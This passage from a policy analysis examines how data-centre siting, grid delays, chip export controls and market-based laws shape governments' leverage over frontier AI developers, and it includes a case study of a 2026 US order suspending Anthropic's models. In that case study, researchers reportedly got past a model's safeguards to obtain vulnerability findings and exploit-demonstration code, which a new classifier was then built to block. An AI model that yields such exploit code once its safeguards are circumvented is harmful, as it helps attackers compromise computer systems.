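Electricity usually takes longer. Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but the American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, Fortune (2026) reports. Data centres need their own connections too, and CSIS's *Large Load Reform* says developers in some regions wait as long as seven years to bring new facilities online. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the average wait for a 100-megawatt connection is seven years, according to Electrical Contractor's *How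 long does it take to power a data center*. Most manufacturers take two to four years to supply a large transformer.

Sites can still open within two years because companies look for places with spare power, apply before they start building, or generate their own electricity. The largest new proposals still rely on generation entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). A company with its own gas turbines doesn't need the grid operator, but it needs fuel and usually an air pollution permit.

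In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large customers. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* says the aim is to handle connection requests within 90 days. In return, data centres might have to bring their own power or use less when the grid is under stress. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, had planned to curtail large customers without matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

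These delays make an existing connection valuable. A company that abandoned a working site in Ohio could put up another building fairly quickly, but it might wait years for the power to run it.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In September 2025, companies were building more than 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds worldwide, about three-quarters of it in the United States, according to *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026). Arnold expected the 14 largest publicly owned operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion the year before. A Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put spending by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion,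 or 2% of US GDP.

New data centre proposals are less concentrated in North America. The Uptime Institute found that the region accounted for 80% of the power in proposals for sites above 100 megawatts in 2025, but 64% in the first half of 2026. The share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Many proposed sites are never built, and a few gigawatt-scale campuses can shift the percentages, so half a year of data is weak evidence of a trend.

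### Chips and the rules on exporting them

American companies design most AI chips but manufacture few of them. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips inside American data centres, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other suppliers, mainly in South Korea, provide stacks of fast memory, which a packaging plant joins to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this supply chain as increasingly strained.

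A developer that moves to another country still depends on these companies. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The US government can restrict chips made in Taiwan because its export rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology.

Those rules restrict the supply of chips to Chinese companies and, since 2023, have also required a licence to export them to the Gulf states.

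In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the diffusion rule. It divided the world into the United States and 18 close allies, a large middle group whose chip imports it limited, and countries such as China that it largely excluded. American cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation to build in the middle group instead of a licence for each site. In exchange, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country, such as the United Arab Emirates.

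Those limits would have created a legal anchor where there was no physical one. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. The government can still refuse a licence for a particular destination, but that is a different power from requiring a company to keep half its computing at home.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. But an American developer with shareholders and auditors would find it very hard to plan its next laboratory around smuggled chips.

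### Who has money in the ground

Frontier sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If the owner can't move that investment, the host government should gain leverage once the site is running, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* presents this as a danger of state regulation. Its example is a hypothetical law against storing private data in Northern Virginia, which Virginia's politicians could use to extract favours because AI companies could not move their infrastructure to another state. But a regulator who wanted better protection for model weights would have the same leverage.

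A data centre's cost is less firmly sunk than a refinery's. Chips and servers account for much of it, and the owner can move them by lorry. Suppose a chip has a useful life of five years and a move puts it out of use for six months. The owner loses a tenth of the chip's working life and pays for transport. That is expensive, but much less so than scrapping a refinery. The owner also has to leave behind the building, cooling system and grid connection, and find another site with enough power.

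The company that invested in a data centre may also not be the developer that uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon owns the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. If Indiana imposed a heavy burden on developers that train there, Anthropic could in principle move its next training run elsewhere, and Amazon would have to find another tenant. Anthropic's losses would depend on what its contract obliged it to pay. A long contract that is hard to exit could tie a developer to a site almost as well as ownership does, but the developer could still move its offices.

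Google and Microsoft both develop models and own data centres, so they have more to lose by relocating than developers that rent. A rule aimed at a site's owner would be harder to avoid than one aimed at the tenant, though the owner may know little about the tests its tenant runs on a new model.

### Capacity that nobody has built yet

Growth in capacity weakens the anchor much more than moving equipment by lorry does. If capacity doubles every *d* months, a share of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*) of the capacity in use *t* months from now is not yet running. With a doubling time of one year, that share is 75% after two years, so a government that relied on the sunk cost of today's sites would by then have a hold on only a quarter of the capacity developers were using.

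Growth has been faster since mid-2024, with the largest site's IT power doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 81% of the largest site's IT power two years from now would come from capacity not yet built. Stanford HAI reports that the world's total AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If that continued, today's chips would provide only about 9% of the capacity in use two years from now.

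Some of the remainder can no longer go elsewhere. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, and its five largest planned sites, all due by 2028, are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. They should have about 9.1 gigawatts of IT power when complete, some of which is already running. Companies have bought the land and signed equipment contracts, so a new rule in 2027 would probably come too late to affect where most of that capacity goes.

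The pace may also slow. The biggest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.2 times today's record and implies a doubling time of roughly 16 months. If total capacity grew at that pace, about 65% of the capacity in use two years from now would still be new. Some company may build a bigger site by then.

The threat to build elsewhere therefore applies mostly to sites that would open in 2029 or later. A legislature can pass a moderately burdensome rule without causing developers to abandon half-built campuses, but developers choose sites often enough that the legislature would soon face their next decision about where to build.

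### The Gulf as an alternative

The Gulf states can offer land, energy and money. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The target for starting operations is 2026, according to The Story Watch's *What is an AI Data Center?* In Saudi Arabia, the developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, where the first 300 megawatts should open in 2028, according to Epoch AI's list of planned sites. The $5 billion probably doesn't cover the chips, since it is a small sum for a site of this size.

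The host governments physically control the buildings, but they need US permission to fill them with advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At around two kilowatts a chip, each company's allowance would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site. In a dispute, the Emirates could cut off the electricity or seize the chips, but would risk losing the next shipment.

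The Gulf is therefore a weak alternative for a developer trying to escape a federal safety rule. The federal government could refuse the licences, or grant them on condition that the developer follow the same rule abroad. Conflict in the region is another risk. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, although it probably wouldn't stop the wider construction boom.

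Other countries will add capacity too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in large projects outside the United States, Europe and China. It puts China's share of world capacity in 2031 at around 15%, Europe's at 5% and the remaining countries' at 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States. If that is right, developers will have more foreign sites to choose from, but most of the world's capacity will still be under US jurisdiction.

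### The state with the rule and the state with the chips

American states are in a weaker position because those that regulate frontier developers mostly don't host the developers' biggest data centres. The states with the most sites in Epoch AI's database are Texas with 14, Ohio and Virginia with seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. California, New York and Illinois, which have passed the frontier AI laws, are not among them.

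California has eight sites with clusters of AI chips, second only to Texas with 17, according to a count cited in *The Changing Face of US Data Center Distribution* by Upsite, a company that sells cooling products. But none of the five largest operating sites or the five largest planned ones is in California. If the state wanted to stop a dangerous training run the way HSE can stop a platform, its inspectors would probably have no building to enter. The state would then have to act against the company through its offices, managers and customers.

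California has little to lose in data centres by enforcing SB 53, because developers can't threaten to cancel campuses they never planned to build there. Ohio would have more reason to worry, since its officials would have to weigh a safety rule against construction jobs and tax revenue. A state with few anchors may therefore be freer to pass a strict law, even though it has fewer ways to enforce one.

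On 14 July 2026, New York's Governor Hochul halted permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year and announced DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The operator Digital Realty told Reuters, in *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), that the halt would probably push investment out of the state. Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that New York had not attracted the largest sites even before the halt. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

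The mismatch disappears at the federal level because the US government has authority over the developers, chip exports and most of the world's AI computing capacity. The European Union, by contrast, has passed the strictest law of the three but has few of the chips.

### Texas stops the queue

Texas has the most AI data centres of any state and has marketed itself as a friendly place to build them. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new ones to the main Texas grid until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of those requests. ERCOT, which runs the grid, postponed the study that would have allocated power to the first group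 of projects.

Each project had to disclose its tax breaks and other financing, expected power and water use, plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbours, and who controlled it. Any project that failed to comply would be refused a connection. The order greatly increased disclosure. Before it, the state's utility commission had asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered a survey of more than 250 questions.

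ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but did not make grid connection conditional on their agreement. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six had indicated they were open to it by 3 December. ERCOT thought some were reluctant to reveal their exact locations, and offered to publish only the county. The surveys before and after the order covered somewhat different groups, and the governor's personal attention may have contributed, but the rise from 7% to 95% is hard to explain without the threat to withhold power.

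Texas was rationing scarce grid access rather than exploiting sunk costs in the way Vernon described, because most of these projects had not been built. Even if four-fifths of the requests had disappeared, the rest would have exceeded the state's record demand. Many of the requests were probably speculative, and losing those applicants would have helped the state. Under draft rules, a project that withdrew would also have had to pay the utility's costs and would have got back only 20% of its remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), though regulators were considering larger refunds.

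Companies could avoid the pause without leaving Texas, because it didn't cover projects that generated all their own power or those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. On 21 September Abbott tried to close part of this gap by also telling the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres. Campaigners found that an automated system was still clearing some construction permits, and the regulator then suspended them and required paper applications.

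The pause on environmental permits ended in November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, citing Politico, reports that one of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott had by then lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. She takes office in January 2027. Companies that chose Texas for its light regulation may find it one of the hardest states to build in, and it is too early to know how many will go elsewhere.

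Texas used its leverage to protect its electricity, water and neighbourhoods. It didn't ask developers how they test their models or protect the weights, although the same threat would presumably have made them answer. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would stop states from using the threat in that way. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* reports that the White House asks Congress to leave the siting of data centres to local authorities but says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". If Congress adopted the framework, a county could still turn away a data centre because of its water use, but a state probably couldn't make approval depend on the developer's safety framework.

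## Whether a frontier developer can leave the United States

A developer that moves from California to Texas is still under federal law, which it could escape only by leaving the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop such a move and probably would. It concludes that developers cannot bargain by threatening to relocate.

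Redwood argues that a company leaving the United States would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its weights, because the government could still reach it if it rented chips from an American cloud provider. Redwood claims that the president can block most of this without asking Congress, that no company could hide a move on that scale, and that the political will to stop it already exists. A developer that left its American assets behind would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead.

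### The two federal powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control exports of goods, software and technology. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, as Freshfields explains. The bureau's Export Administration Regulations set out which items need a licence and for which destinations or users.

A company that ships its own chips to its own building in another country has exported them, even though it sold nothing. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related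 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The second power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. If there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A developer could hardly relocate without such transactions, since it would need to buy or rent buildings and pay suppliers in its new country. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

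The emergency powers require a threat from abroad. An American company's decision to leave is not obviously one, although Redwood points out that the government has interpreted this requirement broadly. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says an AI model and its outputs arguably qualify. Redwood doesn't think the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs would help a developer, because a ban on moving assets, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

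### Chips, money, weights and staff

Redwood's case is strongest on chips. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Most developers also rent their chips, so they would need the cooperation of the owner, who would face the same penalties. A developer that had already built data centres abroad would still need new chips every few years, and the government could press manufacturers to refuse to supply them by threatening to cut off the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. Redwood admits it has no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is.

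American rules currently require a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). An American developer could ship chips for its own use to any other country without a licence until the president acted to change the rule.

Money is also easy to block. A sanctioned developer would lose its American investors and bank accounts. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would refuse to serve it, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

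The claim about secrecy is much weaker for weights, because an employee can copy them abroad in minutes. Redwood answers that using the weights would expose the company, since a highly capable model would appear without a long training run behind it. But the government also has to restrict the weights before somebody sends them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including weights produced abroad on chips subject to American rules. That export-control category no longer exists. Officials could instead restrict the weights by sending the company a letter, if they learned of the plan in time.

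Staff are the hardest part of a developer to keep in the United States. Redwood accepts that its measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with laboratories still in the country. That seems right for the first year or two. It is a weaker guide to what a well-funded group of researchers could build in a decade, though by then they would have started a new company rather than moved the old one.

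If Redwood is broadly right, the regulator's bargaining position is very strong. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer whose business was worth 100 at home could leave with a business worth 50, so it would tolerate a burden of up to 50. If it also lost most of its chips, weights and money by leaving, it might keep only 5, and would then tolerate a burden of up to 95.

As evidence of political will, Redwood cites the White House's description of AI dominance as a "national security imperative", bipartisan votes for chip restrictions and public support for controlling exports of powerful models. These show what officials and voters say they want, but in June 2026 the government indicated more directly what it would do.

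### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

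At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline for complying at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

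Anthropic complied with the directive, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the statement, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and other public models could find the same flaws. The statement added that withdrawing a model for such a reason would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt new releases across the industry.

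#### The disputed legal basis

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the export regulations that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, so even a Canadian software developer needed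 a licence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that answering a user's question counts as an export. When a user in Paris sends a prompt and receives a reply, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau had advised since 2009 that remote access to software alone, like the rental of computing capacity, was not an export. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and that bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau could already regulate such access.

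The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, so giving them access reveals some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds little support for this argument in the rules for ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations still don't count giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

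In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and thinks some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. He shares the doubts about remote use, but thinks export law fits weights best. A developer that left the country would have to take its weights with it, so the government would have a better legal case for stopping it than it had for shutting down Fable 5.

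On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met the act's consultation and public notice requirements for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same capability. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said at a July hearing that other departments had not needed to review the decision, and that Commerce had based it on its own assessment of the risks.

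#### The withdrawal

Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on 26 June, allowing selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in talks and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releases.

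Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

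Anthropic also tested whether the flaw had mattered. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. If the results are right, the shutdown removed very little capability that an attacker couldn't have found elsewhere.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and prompt notice of significant ways around its safeguards.

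### A hold over products

The episode shows that the federal government can make a developer withdraw its best model worldwide in an evening, without a court order or a vote in Congress. Anthropic had legal arguments that several specialists took seriously, but it complied first and negotiated afterwards. It eventually gave the government more access than the law required.

An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary scheme.

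But the order was a poor substitute for a safety-plan regime. When HSE orders changes to an accepted safety case, it must give reasons and allow at least 28 days, and the operator can appeal. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes and didn't hold it to its published safety framework or any other stated standard. Export law also doesn't match the hazard very well. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the same flaw. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance around the world.

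Anthropic was also not trying to leave. It wanted its customers back, so it had good reason to cooperate. A developer determined to leave might copy its weights abroad before any letter arrived, and we can't infer from the June order what would happen then.

### Slow departures and friendly countries

A developer could avoid a confrontation by keeping its headquarters in California and building each new data centre abroad. Redwood expects a gradual departure to provoke a backlash too, and cites the Biden administration's requirement that companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States as evidence of political will. But that requirement is no longer in force, and the November 2026 rule exempts American companies from its new country restrictions.

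The exemption would let a developer expand in Malaysia or Brazil, but the government would see from the monthly reports how much capacity the developer was sending there. A developer that moved its headquarters out of the United States would lose the exemption. Slowly diverting data centre capacity abroad therefore looks feasible, but moving the company looks much less so.

Washington might hesitate more to punish a developer that moved to an ally such as France or Britain than one that moved to the Gulf. Redwood argues that the government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services. The United States has previously used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. The June order also supports Redwood's argument, because it made no exception for allies. The European Commission responded that the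 controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

### Courts and presidents

A developer could also go to court, as Anthropic did successfully. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim". She ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

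That took six months. A court had earlier refused to suspend the supply-chain risk label during the litigation, reasoning that financial harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the export order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. A company that could not pay its staff or use its chips might not last long enough to win. Litigation therefore limits how the government can treat a developer that stays, but it probably wouldn't protect one that was leaving.

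The more serious objection is that a president who wants to keep developers in the country, as Redwood argues he would, may not want to regulate them. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb the states' power to regulate AI. If Congress passed a strict safety law over the objections of a president like him, that president would control both the enforcement of the law and the licences that make leaving hard. He could enforce the law weakly, so that the developer had no need to leave, or let it train its models abroad. The executive's power to keep a developer in the country therefore helps a safety regulator only when the two want the same thing.

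### Austria's bid for Anthropic

Anthropic's troubles in the United States led some European politicians to propose bringing the company to Europe. After the Pentagon dispute, Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to make Anthropic an offer, DW reports. During the June shutdown, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the EU should consider hosting the company, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*.

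Pröll complained that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the technology overnight. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that he wanted Anthropic's headquarters in Europe and proposed talks about legal certainty, market access, capital and shared values. Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii*, relaying Bloomberg, notes that he gave no details of how the company would operate there. Pröll conceded that people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

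Nothing public appears to have come of the idea. Two days after the Reuters report, Washington lifted the controls, which removed the immediate grievance. Virkkunen had already taken a different approach on 15 June, when, according to China Daily (2026), she called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models.

Austria was offering protection from an unpredictable government, which a developer might well value. It was not offering laxer safety rules, since the EU's AI Act is stricter than anything Anthropic faces in America. Moving would also require permission to export Anthropic's weights and an assured supply of American chips, neither of which Austria could offer.

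### What a state cannot do

These restrictions apply to leaving the country, not to moving between states. Congress gave the president the power to control exports, and no state has an equivalent power. The Constitution also limits how far a state may obstruct trade with other states. A developer that moves its chips, model weights and researchers from California to Texas is not exporting them, so it needs no export licence, and the move gives its bank no reason to close its account.

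California's closest substitute, Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI, binds only one company. Redwood is therefore probably right that federal policymakers should give little weight to a threat to leave the United States, but its argument is no reason for California legislators to dismiss a threat to move to Austin.

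## Laws that attach to the market instead of the site

Under market-based jurisdiction, a law applies to any company that sells or operates in a territory, wherever the company or its machines are. California probably can't stop a developer from moving to Austin, but a law of this kind would still bind the developer if it kept its Californian customers.

In the earlier hypothetical example, tying the law to sales raised the burden the developer would tolerate from 13 to 40, because the developer could then avoid the law only by giving up its home customers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has used this point to argue against predictions that developers would leave California.

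### Who is covered, and on what connection

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, and a free release can count if it is part of a commercial activity. An American developer that trains in Texas and sells access to a customer in Lyon is therefore covered, and would remain so if it moved to Abu Dhabi.

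The Act applies more widely to AI systems, which combine a model with the software that puts it to use. It also covers organisations in the EU that use them, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. Yew and colleagues note that providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, much as the owner of a drilling rig must give the British authority an address in Great Britain.

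SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The definition doesn't mention California or sales, so a developer that trains its next model in Malaysia still meets it. Creating a subsidiary doesn't get a developer around the $500 million revenue test, because the test includes affiliates. The statute's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines affiliates as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a common owner with it. In practice, the law can only be enforced against a company with some link to California, because a Californian court needs authority over it. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) addresses its advice to companies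 that do business in California.

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer might argue that a model answering New Yorkers from a data centre in Virginia isn't operating in New York. Google made a similar argument when it was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, claiming that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues recount that the court refused to dismiss the case, emphasising that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

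### Comply, evade or withdraw

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the contest between governments and technology companies as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct in its own territory. The company then complies, withdraws or evades the rule. Evasion here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first one, which can be legal. Finally, the government tolerates the evasion, enforces the rule harder or extends it to conduct abroad.

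Google's book-scanning project shows how the second step can succeed. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence to copyright claims, and Europeans could still use the service. Congress took the third step in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. It responded with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

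Within one country, the game can end in four ways:

- The government leaves the technology unregulated.
- Companies comply.
- Some companies comply while others evade, and the government puts up with it.
- Companies withdraw from the market.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even for digital products, partly because companies expect the government to respond. The EU responded before any company had moved, by writing the AI Act to cover foreign providers.

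Incentives change when other countries are involved. A country with lax rules can attract companies and share in their gains, as Ireland did with jobs and exports from technology companies, while its neighbours bear some of the harm. Governments may also treat a technology as a contest that only one of them can win. The outcome then depends mainly on how much governments' preferences differ and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

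| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments agree to narrow them | Competition law |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rule everywhere to keep a single product | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
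| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation in AI regulation, with occasional bursts of cooperation. In a shorter account of the same research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that companies may read the Trump administration's deregulatory order of January 2025 as an invitation to shift operations to the United States. But a company that moved and kept its European customers would still be subject to the AI Act.

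The model does not estimate the costs of moving or complying, so it is better for listing possible outcomes than for predicting which one will occur. It does help identify a weakness in the AI Act, which requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright law is still tied to territory, and it is unsettled whether the EU's covers training outside the EU. A developer could therefore have a reason to train elsewhere even though the Act applies to it.

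### The Brussels effect

Unilateral imposition is better known as the Brussels effect, a term coined by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She argues that the EU can set rules for the whole world without a treaty if five conditions hold. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the rules must be strict. The target of the rules must be inelastic, meaning that companies can't move it to escape them. The product must be indivisible, meaning that a separate version for other countries isn't worth making.

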